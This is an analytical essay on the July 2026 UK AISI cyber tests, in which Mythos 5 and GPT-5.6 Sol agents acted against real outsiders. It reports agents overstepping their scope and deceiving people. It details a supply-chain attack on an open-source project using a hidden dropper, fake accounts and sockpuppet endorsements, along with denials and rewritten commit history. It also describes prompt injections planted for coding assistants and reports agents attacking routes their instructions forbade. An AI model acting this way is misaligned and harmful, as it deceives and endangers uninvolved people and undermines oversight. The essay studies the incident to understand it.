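# Task-driven overreach or misalignment? Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 cyber tests

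## What was being tested, and what do the two readings claim?

In late July 2026, AI agents being tested at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real people and organisations on the open internet who had nothing to do with the test. Nearly all of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and made up several people to vouch for it. AISI's security staff caught this on 28 July, and the institute disclosed it on 4 August. Since then, people have mostly argued about what kind of failure this was, and much of the disagreement comes from using the same few words to mean different things.

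An agent, in this field, is a language model that works on a task over many steps, running commands and using tools without a human approving each one. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which answers a question with text, an agent is given a goal and a computer and may keep working for a day or more.

### What AISI set out to measure

AISI is a research organisation within the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its role is to find out what the most advanced models can do and identify risks before they reach the public. One such risk is people using models to break into computer systems, so AISI regularly tests whether models can do this.

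The basic exercise is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), in which the tester hides a piece of data, the flag, behind some defence and the attacker has to retrieve it. Scoring is easy because the attacker either has the flag or doesn't. Models have quickly become good at CTFs. AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level CTFs before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, succeeds at them 73% of the time. But even a hard CTF tests one skill in isolation, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across several machines and parts of a network. To test whether an agent can do that, testers build a cyber range, a simulated network in which the agent has to find its own way from one machine to the next. The July exercise combined the two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the assignment as retrieving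 a flag from a simulated network.

AISI ran this exercise with the developers' cyber classifiers turned off and internet access enabled. It had a reason for each choice, though both sound reckless in hindsight.

Cyber classifiers are filters that a developer puts around a model to block dangerous cyber requests in ordinary use. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do has to get them out of the way, because a blocked request gives information about the filter and none about the model behind it. AISI can switch them off as a trusted testing partner, and Anthropic calls running without such safeguards standard for cybersecurity evaluations. (It would be a mistake to picture a model with its classifiers off as a model with no safety training. The classifier is an extra layer, and whatever the model learned in training about how to behave stays in place when the filter goes.)

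AISI gave the agents internet access because a capable human attacker has it, so a test without it would understate what a model could do in such a person's hands. AISI also wanted the agents to be able to download the tools they needed, though that hardly requires access to the whole internet. Open access was standard in AISI's cyber testing at the time, but AISI has since ended the practice. Its other kinds of evaluation already had fine-grained network controls. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the lack of any network sandboxing the most surprising part of AISI's account.

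A sandbox is a sealed-off environment for running software that isn't fully trusted. AISI had one in the sense that the agents worked inside virtual machines that cut them off from the institute's other systems, but nothing comparable separated them from everyone else. The agents reached outsiders over a connection that AISI had opened on purpose, which is why AISI insists that no model escaped.

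### The evaluation of 25 to 28 July

AISI ran the tests to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It tested seven models on the two ranges in 122 runs: 43 with Mythos 5, 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 44 with the other five. Testers repeat a task many times because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In some of the runs, a fault in the prompt made the task look impossible by the intended route.

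Every such test has a scope, meaning the systems and actions the tester has authorised. Actions outside the scope are unsanctioned. AISI found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of the 122 runs, nine with Mythos 5 and one with GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI was testing capability, specifically whether agents can break into networks. AISI distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of whether it will misbehave when it has the chance, and considers the latter a much harder scientific problem. Someone designing a test of whether agents respect limits would have written the limits down, made sure that each task was solvable within them, and recorded what the agent had reason to believe about its surroundings. AISI's set-up was not built to produce evidence about behaviour, so the evidence it did produce leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

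### Overreach, misalignment and loss of control

The terms are easier to understand with a human example. A bank hires a penetration tester, who attacks a client's systems with permission to find weak points. The contract names the bank's own network. After a week without success, the tester notices that the bank installs updates from a small software firm. He breaks into the firm, plants his code in the next update, and gets into the bank that way. The bank had never mentioned the firm, which had not agreed to any of this.

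The tester's behaviour is task-driven overreach. He went beyond what the client had authorised, but only to complete the assigned job. He had no other goal, such as taking the firm's customer list to sell.

Misalignment is a model's failure to act as its developers and operators intend. The usual definitions cover much more than an AI with secret plans of its own, which is what the word suggests to many people. In October AISI (2026) described alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given". An agent could exceed those limits while working loyally on its task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introductory essay by Carter Musheno for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a range of misalignment. The range runs from ordinary errors, such as misunderstanding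 the context of a question, to a lasting objective incompatible with human safety or control, which Musheno says no study has shown in a deployed frontier model. The middle of the range covers cases where a model exploits a loophole, conceals something or does harm because this advances a goal, which may be one that a person assigned. Our penetration tester, if he were a model, would belong in the middle.

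The bank's contract named a network, but a limit can also be implied. If the contract had only told the tester to get the payroll file, without mentioning other companies, most people would still think the tester had no business attacking the software firm, because a professional knows this without being told. In his essay, Musheno likewise counts it as a failure when a model puts winning ahead of implied constraints. One disagreement about the July tests is whether to expect the same background knowledge of a model, and whether to blame the model for lacking it rather than the person who wrote the instructions.

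Loss of control is the loosest of the three terms. Broadly, it means that AI systems act outside human direction, but writers differ on whether humans must also be unable to stop them. If the bank finds out on the third day and phones the tester, and he stops at once, then the bank never lost control in the narrow sense, though in the wide sense it lacked control while it didn't know what he was doing. Whether the July case counts as loss of control also depends on which meaning is used. AISI had terminated all the runs and isolated the machines involved within an hour of the alert, and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. But the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert, and AISI had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran.

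We can ask three separate questions about an agent that has done something like this: what goal it had, whether it respected the limits on pursuing that goal, and whether humans could stop it. Any combination of answers is possible. A tester who robs the software firm for his own profit may still stop when the client calls, while one who wants only the bank's payroll file may have switched off his phone, so the client can't stop him.

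The tester may have believed that the software firm belonged to the bank, or that the bank had set it up as part of the exercise. In that case he crossed the line by mistake, and how much we blame him depends on how carefully he checked before he acted. A human tester would rarely doubt that the people he writes to exist, but an agent that has spent its whole run inside a simulated network might. AISI said in August that it couldn't yet tell to what extent the agents believed their targets were part of a fictional scenario.

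Much of the public discussion mixes these questions together. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes three experts on the July case and others like it, and all three could be right, because each answers a different question. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, talks about the goal: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, is concerned with limits, and with agents that repeatedly took routes their operators hadn't authorised when those routes looked useful. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, talks about supervision, and says the common failure in the recent incidents was that nobody was monitoring the agents.

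### The two readings

The first reading is task-driven overreach. AISI told the agents to break into a network, removed the filters, gave them internet access and did not tell them to leave outsiders alone. The agents then tried whatever might lead to the flag, and some of those attempts involved real people. On this view, the agents were only trying to complete the assignment, and the problem is mostly for the people who write the tasks and build the test environments to fix.

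The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) comes close to this in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. After reading the prompt AISI had published, he concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules more than broken them, like a genie that grants a wish to the letter. Willison called the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet connection and the missing classifiers.

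The other reading is misalignment. Nobody told the agents to deceive anyone, and a properly trained model should leave bystanders alone without being reminded. If an agent forges identities and pressures a stranger once this seems to help with the task, its training has failed in this respect, and the failure could recur wherever people give agents long tasks and little supervision. Those who go further and call it loss of control stress how late AISI found out and how much depended on alert people outside the institute.

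The two readings contradict each other less than the dispute over them suggests. "The agent was only trying to complete its task" is a claim about the agent's goal. "The agent was misaligned" is, for most of the people who say it, a claim about limits. An agent can pursue nothing but its task and still be misaligned, just as a penetration tester can be devoted to a client's assignment and still be someone the client should never hire again. AISI itself holds both views. In its August account, it says that the agent fundamentally acted to solve the cyber range. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, by AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), treated the same events as alignment failures, while adding that secure test environments are essential however well a model behaves.

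The readings disagree about how much the task and the conditions explain by themselves. If they explain nearly everything, an agent given a solvable task, or clear information that the maintainer is a real person outside the exercise, should stop the behaviour and look for another route. If the fault lies in the model, at least some agents should carry on despite having that information.

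## What did the agents do?

Both readings have to fit the same evidence, most of which comes from one Mythos 5 agent that kept going for about a day and a half. AISI gave the details in a technical report in August, and Anthropic reviewed the nine Mythos 5 transcripts for its October assessment.

### The count

AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 in its nine out-of-scope runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in its only out-of-scope run. The other five models took none.

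The 19 entries vary widely in seriousness. The worst is an attempt to insert malicious code into software that real people use. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* lists milder ones, such as an appeal against an account suspension and a page where agents left each other messages. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes all 19 as attempts to hack third parties, which makes them sound more uniform than they were.

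AISI says that the 19 actions fall into a few connected behaviours and come mainly from a single agent's sustained line of activity, with a handful of related actions elsewhere.

Mythos 5 went outside the scope in 21% of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, but AISI itself cautions, as Red Sky Alliance notes, that the 19 is a count and not a rate. The runs also weren't independent of each other, which makes the rates harder to interpret. Some agents found and used accounts and instructions that agents in other runs had left in public, and GPT-5.6 Sol's one out-of-scope run used something that another company's agent had left. The gap between Mythos 5 and everything else is still wide, at nine runs in 43 against one in 79, but Mythos 5's nine runs partly built on each other, so they are weaker evidence than nine independent runs would be.

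### The main run

Most of the events took place on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Each project has its own repository, and if the project is open-source, anyone can read and use the code. An outsider who wants to change something sends a pull request, which is a proposed change. A maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, reviews it and either merges it or rejects it. Maintainers often get pull requests from strangers, so a fix from someone they didn't know was not unusual in itself.

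According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt told the agents to act as cybersecurity experts, break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. It listed the networks that were in scope and named several systems that were not. The range, called Doing Life, had two versions, and the agent in this run was working on the harder one. According to SC Media, AISI had mistakenly given some agents on that version the prompt for the other. In this run, the prompt prohibited the intended way in.

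The agent tried the remaining routes, and they failed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the agent then noticed a machine inside the test network contacting GitHub. This suggested another way in, because if the machine regularly fetched and installed a piece of software from GitHub, anyone who could alter that software could get into the machine. This is called a supply-chain attack, and our penetration tester carried one out when he got into the bank through its software firm.

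The tester knew which firm supplied the bank, though, and the agent had to guess. It searched the internet for terms associated with the fictional range. As Gooding, in *UK Cyber Test*, a detailed retelling of AISI's technical report, explains, coincidental matches led it to two developers and a repository with no connection to AISI or the test. SC Media adds another coincidence. The developer's email address used a domain that the agent had already come across in its sandbox, in a stored record of internet names that machines there had looked up. One can see how this might have looked like confirmation. From then on the agent treated the project, called myNetwork, as its way into the range, along with a second project by the same developer called myPhotos. (In its reasoning it referred to the people behind them as "personas", Järviniemi and colleagues report.)

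The guess was wrong. The agent expected an automatic update inside the range to install the altered software, but the project had no link to the range. A merged pull request would have exposed myNetwork's real users to malicious code without bringing the agent any closer to the flag.

The agent still prepared thoroughly. It collected the developers' email addresses, looked through their GitHub activity and created several accounts under false identities. It used a proxy service and Tor, an anonymity network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get past GitHub's sign-up checks.

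The agent then submitted its pull request, presented as an ordinary bug fix to stop the program from crashing. The request also contained a hidden dropper, a small program that fetches and runs more harmful code. Gooding reports that AISI found three successive versions of the malicious code. One avoided running during automated checks, where it might have been noticed, and another made the installation look successful while it downloaded a further script in the background. The agent wrote that it had done "a quick self-review" and thought the change was ready to merge.

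The agent then wrote to both developers under invented names and sent five file transfers, also from invented senders. Two carried malicious code, and the other three were attempts to persuade the maintainer to merge and release the change. According to SC Media, the malicious ones were meant to infect the developers' computers and capture their GitHub credentials, which would have let the agent merge the pull request itself, without the maintainer's consent.

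The agent also targeted the developers' AI coding assistants, tools that read through a project and carry out tasks on it. It used prompt injection, which means planting text where such a tool will read it and mistake it for an instruction. The agent filed a bug report on myPhotos containing an instruction hidden from anyone looking at the page. The instruction addressed three well-known assistants by name (Claude Code, Codex and Cursor) and told them to download and run a script. AISI's diagram of the run, as Willison describes it, also shows a fake message that the agent left for the next AI agent to read. Writing in the style of an automated bot, the agent claimed that the pull request had been approved and was only waiting to be merged.

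### Sinan Can Demir's warning

The person who got in the way was Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas. AISI did not name him, but he later talked to Reuters, and SC Media retells his account. Demir warned the maintainer in public that the pull request contained malware. He also found the hidden instruction in the myPhotos bug report. (SC Media has him finding it while he looked into the pull request. In Gooding's version, the bug report seems to have come first.)

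Demir ran the suspicious code inside a container, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. The agent was briefly able to run commands inside the container, but it didn't get out and found no credentials there.

After the warning, the agent used miraholt31, the account that had submitted the change, to post a denial: "Nothing in my PR downloads or executes anything." It then joined the discussion from a second account, lbrandt-dev, posing as a myNetwork user who had reviewed the code independently and found no malware in it. It used the first account to thank the second for "the independent verification".

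According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in AISI's diagram, it also planned to hold back the second account's comment for a few minutes "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". It's hard to see this as anything but a plan to mislead readers, whether or not the agent thought they were real. The plan also rules out the most innocent explanation, that the agent was careless about which account it was using.

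Besides issuing denials, the agent edited its earlier posts and rewrote the recorded history of its code changes to make them look harmless. It claimed it had accidentally left the malicious part in after private testing. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's reading of the transcript, reports that the agent called the problem an "honest mistake" and pretended to correct it while trying to put the malicious code back in. According to AISI, it also considered continuing under a new identity. Throughout, it kept urging the maintainer to merge the code.

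It partly worked. Demir told Reuters that he hadn't realised he was arguing with an AI, and that he began to doubt his conclusion after reading the replies from both accounts. He tested the code, with some help from Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in working out what it did, and found that he had been right.

The maintainer concluded that the pull request contained a malicious dropper and closed it. According to XenoSpectrum, the agent kept attacking until it reached its token limit, the cap on how much text a model may process in one run. The main run had lasted 34.5 hours by then. If that account is right, no one at AISI stopped the attack before the agent reached the limit.

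### The other eight Mythos 5 runs

Anthropic covered the other eight transcripts in a separate chapter. According to XenoSpectrum, the agents in six of these runs repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password. This was presumably the virtual machine they were already working on, since AISI found no attempt to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. In five runs, the agent expected an AI system to review its code and tried to plant instructions that would steer the review. The transcripts also include a fake payment-confirmation page meant to spread malware, an upload of malware to a file-sharing service, and an attempt to log in to a real developer's GitHub account. XenoSpectrum adds that none of this is known to have compromised anyone's system.

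Much of this resembles parts of the main run. An agent would use a hidden instruction in one run and a bogus web page in another, but without the day and a half of sustained pressure on the same few people. The myNetwork attack happened only once, so "nine of 43 runs" does not mean nine attacks like it.

Agents made use of each other in these runs, which is new. AISI had kept the runs separate, but all the agents had access to the open internet, so they could find what others posted in public. Gooding describes how this happened. In one Mythos 5 run, the agent used a GitHub account to send commands to its own malicious code, and it left the account's access token, which works much like a password, on a public page. Agents in other runs found the token and began using the account themselves. Agents also wrote each other operating instructions in a shared repository. One agent publicly offered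 to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts and materials it had left behind.

AISI calls this collaboration between independent agents. The word is fair for the offer and the instructions, but it may suggest more planning than there was. The published accounts don't describe agents dividing up the work or settling on a joint plan. Mostly an agent searched the internet for something useful and came across what another agent had left there, a bit like a burglar who finds the last burglar's ladder still against the wall. (That agents working on the same problem search for the same things probably made such finds more likely.)

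The run with the exposed token also had the widest technical reach. Its agent put malicious code into repositories processed by Dependabot, GitHub's automatic service for tracking the outside software that a project relies on. Dependabot runs in containers on GitHub's own machines, and the agent's code ran in at least 53 of these containers. AISI found no evidence that the code escaped the containers or compromised GitHub's underlying infrastructure.

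GitHub later suspended the account. Mythos 5 lodged an appeal, in which it posed as a human.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions

OpenAI published its own account of GPT-5.6 Sol's part on 4 August, the day after AISI told the company about it. Both actions came from an agent looking for a path into the simulated range.

This agent had found a GitHub token that another lab's agent had left in public, very likely the Mythos 5 token, and used it to check whether a system inside the range was regularly contacting GitHub or some other update service. A similar clue had sent the main Mythos 5 agent to myNetwork, but this agent tried to test the idea before building on it. Under the same heading, OpenAI includes attempts to recover accounts and to get round limits on the number of requests. It also includes the registration of accounts with outside companies that provide DNS, which translates internet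 names into addresses, or tunnelling, which makes a machine on a private network reachable from the public internet.

The other action used such a tunnel. The agent set up a DNS server inside its evaluation environment, loaded it with attack code for a known vulnerability in software on the test range, and then opened the server to the public internet. The set-up didn't work, there is no evidence that any real system queried the server, and AISI's infrastructure for it no longer existed after the evaluation ended.

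AISI classed both actions as unsanctioned because the task didn't require them and they involved real accounts and services outside the range. The server had also exposed attack code to the internet, where a stranger's system could in principle have encountered it.

As far as OpenAI and AISI describe them, neither action deceived a person. The agent wrote to nobody and didn't invent a colleague or reviewer to persuade anyone. Logging in with someone else's token deceives a service about who is using it, but the agent wasn't trying to change a person's judgement. OpenAI has an interest in making its model's part look small, but AISI also attributes both the false identities and the messages to real people to a single effort, the attempted supply-chain attack by Mythos 5.

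The two agents also differed in whom they attacked, though both went beyond the scope. GPT-5.6 Sol aimed its attack code at the simulated range, which it had permission to attack, and used outside services to reach it. The main Mythos 5 agent tried to break into the computers of outsiders, the developers of myNetwork.

### How AISI found out

AISI discovered the agent's activity on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its testing systems through Tor, which the agent was using to hide where it was coming from. Nobody at AISI had noticed the pull request or the argument underneath it, although both were on a public website. Demir and the maintainer had no apparent way of knowing that a government institute was behind the accounts they were dealing with.

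The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious pull request. AISI declared a security incident and stopped all related evaluations. It also suspended access across the organisation to four models, which SC Media lists as Mythos 5, Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI took longer to establish what else had happened. It reviewed all 122 runs, a total of 212,840 messages, by scanning the transcripts automatically and having experts read them. This review produced the count of 19. AISI then checked its older evaluations for similar incidents it might have missed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had by then scanned around 40,000 past transcripts containing close to four million messages.

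AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users they had dealt with. It also contacted the other people and organisations affected, and arranged a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Järviniemi and colleagues write that AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for the review. Until METR reports, the public record of these runs comes only from AISI, which ran the test, and the companies that built the models.

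### What harm was there?

AISI's wording on harm became firmer. In August it said its investigation had not identified any resulting real-world harm, and in October it said that "no real-world harm was caused". The published evidence better supports the August wording, because AISI could not establish whether the recipients of the five file transfers had opened the files. Two of the transfers carried malicious code, though nobody has reported an infection.

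The agents' actions had real but limited effects, as AISI acknowledges. Their code ran on other people's machines at least 54 times, once in Demir's container and at least 53 times in GitHub's. Each time, it ran inside a compartment built to hold untrusted code, and by all accounts it stayed there. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' activity violated its terms of service. A few people also lost time, and an agent nearly talked one of them out of a correct judgement. Searching for stolen data or compromised systems, which seem to be mostly what AISI means by harm, would not reveal that last effect.

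AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. GitHub does hold back the automated checks on a first-time contributor's pull request until a maintainer approves them, and Red Sky Alliance credits this pause with giving the reviewer the chance to catch the malware. But the reviewer still had to look at the code. If the maintainer had believed the two accounts and merged the change, the next release of myNetwork could have carried the malware to everyone who installed it.

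## How far do the task and the test conditions explain it?

In August, AISI said that the agent had acted to solve the cyber range and listed several contributing factors: the agent was persistent, the task was hard and sometimes misconfigured, the internet was open, nobody had built monitoring for the evaluation, and nobody had told the agents to leave the internet or other people alone. The list supports the task-driven reading, since nearly everything on it is a decision or mistake that people at AISI made. But it doesn't show how much each factor contributed, and some of AISI's own figures fit poorly with the idea that together these factors explain everything.

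### The case for task-driven overreach

Every step in the main run, from the GitHub accounts to the invented supporters, served to get code merged that the agent expected a machine in the range to install. This is probably the best evidence for the task-driven reading. Even the cover-up after Demir's warning fits, because a maintainer who believed the warning would never merge anything from that account.

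An agent with some other goal would probably have done a few things that served that goal but didn't help it capture the flag. For example, it might have collected credentials that were useless in the range, or set something up to keep running after the test. Nothing in AISI's August write-up looks like that. The closest example is the accounts and instructions that one agent left for others, which were for solving the same challenge.

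Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI later studied Mythos 5's reasoning during the attack and found it biased. They think the bias probably served only the goal of completing its assigned tasks. They add that this is difficult to analyse, and that their evidence that training caused the bias is indirect because they don't have the details of how the developers trained these models.

Melanie Mitchell sees an old problem in the July events. She explains in Scientific American that machine-learning systems have long found "reward hacks", unexpected shortcuts that technically achieve the goal while violating what the designers intended. For example, a boat-racing program went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Mitchell objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it can hide the human decisions that made the incident possible. The word "unprompted" in the Out-Law News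 headline *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* has a similar problem, because AISI had prompted the agents to attack, though not to attack outsiders.

A commenter under Schneier's post, which compares the models to a genie, writes that such incidents look "less like a model malfunction and more like a specification bug": someone described a boundary, and the agent found the easiest path that the wording didn't cover. The commenter also doubts that alignment training alone can fix this, since a model that gets better at achieving goals also gets better at exploiting badly specified ones. That doesn't quite follow, because a more capable model should also be better at working out what the instructions were meant to say. The dispute is over whether it then acts on that understanding.

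Semafor accepts the task-driven account of what the agents were after, but still thinks the Claude model may have broken its own rules. It notes that the agents were being tested on offensive cyber skills, "so were doing what was asked of them". The same sentence calls the episode alarming because Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave, says they should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive".

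### Is deception part of the job?

The lies are the hardest part of the July events to attribute to the task. AISI writes that it never instructed the agent to deceive and that the deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task. It says this kind of behaviour had been largely theoretical until recently.

However, offensive security work routinely involves deception. A penetration tester hired by a bank may phone its help desk posing as an employee who has forgotten his password, or send the staff a fake invoice to see who opens it. Clients pay for this because real attackers do it, and a test that left it out would make the bank look safer than it is. Even an attack without any conversation usually relies on disguise, such as a malicious program that looks like a harmless one.

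AISI had told the agents to act as cybersecurity experts and break into networks, and had not ruled out social engineering. A model that has learned how experts do this has also learned that they send phishing messages. On this argument, the fake reviewers are weak evidence about whether Mythos 5 would lie to an ordinary user. Similarly, a tester who lies to a bank's help desk won't necessarily lie to the bank's director.

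I think this is a good argument about the method and a poor one about the victims.

The help desk belongs to the bank, which has agreed to the test, but Demir and the maintainer of myNetwork had not agreed to anything. The agent thought of social engineering because it is a normal technique, but no normal job includes using it on people who have no connection to the client.

### What each condition can explain

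Some of the conditions could have given an agent a reason to go outside the range, while others only gave it the opportunity or let it carry on for longer once it had started. The task-driven reading needs reasons as well as opportunities, because an agent that can leave the range but has no reason to do so stays inside it.

The offensive role is the most obvious possible explanation, since an agent playing an attacker looks for things to attack and an agent sorting invoices presumably doesn't. But experiments by Irregular, a security company that also tests models for OpenAI, suggest that agents can overreach without such a role. Irregular gave its agents no instructions about security, offensive or otherwise. When the agents ran into obstacles such as "access denied" errors, they chose a cyber attack as the way to finish the job.

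Irregular's prompts did include encouragement that developers often add to make agents more useful, such as directions to be creative or remarks that the task was urgent. AISI's prompt had something similar. Another commenter under Schneier's post, quoting the appendix of AISI's technical report, says the prompt told the agents, "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". An instruction like this gives an agent a reason to keep going without telling it to do so by any means, though a very literal reader could take it that way.

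The difficulty of the task probably mattered more. AISI sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards more creative and more transgressive solutions. The main run fits this, since the agent turned to GitHub only after the other routes had failed. Something similar happened at OpenAI, where agents had been secretly leaving each other messages in offensive cyber tests since May. The Center for AI Safety reports that this seems to have started when researchers failed to give a model a file it needed, and the model tried to contact other models for help. In both cases a mistake by the testers blocked the intended route, and the agent looked for another that the testers had not thought to close.

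The incident couldn't have happened without open internet access, because an agent needs a connection to write to anyone. AISI says it didn't anticipate that agents with permission to download tools would use the connection to target people. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. This explains why AISI allowed the access, but not why the agent used it to target people.

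The lack of rules for using the internet, by contrast, could have affected what the agent thought it was allowed to do. According to OpenAI, AISI intended everything outside the simulated range to be off limits. But the prompt listed forbidden systems as well as permitted ones. A list of permitted targets alone suggests that everything else is forbidden. Adding a list of forbidden targets can leave a reader unsure about systems on neither list, which apparently included GitHub. The agents also knew they could use the internet for something, but nobody had told them what.

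The missing classifiers explain why nothing blocked the attack. Anthropic deploys classifiers with its general-release models, such as Fable 5, and these might well have stopped a request to write a dropper. The attack would then have failed, but the model would have been just as inclined to try it.

The lack of monitoring mostly explains how long the attack lasted. Someone watching the main run could have ended it at the first fake account, many hours before the agent ran out of tokens. But the lack of monitoring can explain the start of the attack only if the agent knew that nobody was watching and took advantage of it, which AISI doesn't suggest. Not every monitor would have been enough, either. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in an earlier incident at Anthropic, the company's own after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning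 would have made its actions look justified.

### The faulty prompt

The prompt error deserves more attention than the other conditions because it created something close to an accidental experiment. In some runs, AISI mistakenly told the agent not to use the network it needed for the intended solution. The agent could then break the rule, give up, or look for a route that the prompt neither allowed nor forbade.

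XenoSpectrum reports, citing AISI, that ten Mythos 5 runs had such instructions, and that in seven of them the agent tried to attack the forbidden route. The ten runs with the faulty prompt are a different group from the ten that AISI reported in August, in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The August group consists of nine Mythos 5 runs and one GPT-5.6 Sol run. The forbidden route was part of the simulation, so attacking it affected no outsiders and doesn't count towards the August total.

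In the seven runs, agents attacked a network that their instructions specifically prohibited, so Schneier's view that the models found loopholes and broke no rules can't be right for those runs. It may fairly describe the myNetwork attack, since the prompt didn't mention open-source maintainers.

A capture-the-flag task is supposed to have a solution, so an agent that finds the only solution forbidden might suspect a mistake in the prompt, and here it would have been right. A human tester with the same suspicion could be forgiven for going ahead inside a simulation, although asking first would have been better. Three of the ten agents left the forbidden route alone, but the other seven did not, which suggests that a written rule has limited influence on Mythos 5 when following it would keep the model from getting the flag.

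It is harder to say how much of the behaviour on the open internet came from the error. The error can't explain all of it, because AISI reports that in some runs the agent overreached even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. But it could still explain a lot. Ten of Mythos 5's 43 runs had the faulty prompt, and nine of the 43 went outside on the internet. The main run is in both groups, but the totals don't show how many others are. If six of the nine had the faulty prompt, Mythos 5 would have gone outside in six of the ten runs with the error (60%) and three of the 33 without it (9%), and the error would be a large part of the explanation. If only two of the nine had it, the rates would be two in ten and seven in 33, both about 20%, and the error would explain nothing.

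### Comparing the models

If the conditions were sufficient, an agent placed in them should usually go outside the range, whichever model it runs on. Here are the runs with unsanctioned actions on the live internet:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

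The agent took no such action in 112 of the 122 runs, including 34 of the 43 with Mythos 5. Willison's lack of surprise at the attacks seems fair for the evaluation as a whole, because you should expect a capable attacker to misuse an open connection at some point in 122 runs. In any single run, though, the agent usually stayed inside the test environment.

The rates also differ a great deal between models. Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one, and the other five models in none. At Mythos 5's rate, Sol would have done so in about seven runs and the other five models in about nine combined. If the ten out-of-scope runs had been distributed at random among all 122, the chance of Mythos 5 having nine or more of them would have been about 1 in 3,000. So it looks as if something about Mythos 5 itself contributed to the behaviour, and the test conditions allowed it to appear.

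That calculation treats the runs as independent, although some agents used accounts that others had left behind. If only four of the nine Mythos 5 agents went outside on their own initiative, and the other five did so only because they came across something useful, the comparison becomes four against one. Chance alone would give Mythos 5 at least that large a share about one time in twenty. The figure of four is hypothetical, used here to illustrate how quickly the evidence weakens when the runs depend on each other.

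The models may also have faced different conditions. If Mythos 5 got more than its share of runs on the harder range, where the prompt error occurred, that error explains some of its 21%. The commenter who quotes AISI's prompt says that "at least" Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had their classifiers off, so it is less clear whether the other five models did too.

The zero for those five models is also weaker evidence than it looks. They had 44 runs between them, or about nine each if AISI divided the runs evenly. A model as prone to unsanctioned actions as Mythos 5 would take none in nine runs about 12% of the time. As a group, the five do look different from Mythos 5, but each had too few runs to show that it is individually less prone to such actions.

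Differences in skill could also explain part of the gap. To attack myNetwork, an agent had to get past GitHub's sign-up checks, write working malicious code and follow a plan for more than a day. An agent that can't do these things stays in scope whatever its attitude to bystanders. A low rate may therefore reflect restraint or a lack of ability, and the rates alone don't show which.

The comparison therefore gives some reason to think that the conditions weren't enough on their own to cause the behaviour. The strongest evidence is that most agents under broadly similar conditions left outsiders alone. The gap between the models would be weak evidence by itself, but AISI's later simulated tests, which put every model through the same scenarios, also found large differences between them.

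### Rules of engagement

Penetration testers don't usually attack bystanders, even when the job is hard and they have internet access. Defenders of the task-driven reading can reply that these testers work under rules of engagement. Before a test begins, the tester and the client agree on what the tester may attack, which methods are allowed, and whom to call if something goes wrong. A client that doesn't want its staff deceived says so at this stage. AISI's agents had a list of targets but no instructions on how to use the internet or whether they could use social engineering.

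The companies involved in the summer's internet-enabled tests may not have settled these matters either. An unnamed source told Axios that they hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left some ambiguity about how each side expected the tests to run. OpenAI has since said it will review how it and its testers agree on scope, handle credentials and decide when a test must stop, much of which a penetration tester would expect a contract to cover.

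So the agents had less guidance than a professional would have had. But rules of engagement mostly restrict what a tester may do to the client. A client can't authorise a tester to attack anyone else, so AISI couldn't have authorised an attack on myNetwork. The missing rules are a better excuse if the agent sincerely believed the developers were part of the exercise, but then the question is how it came to believe that.

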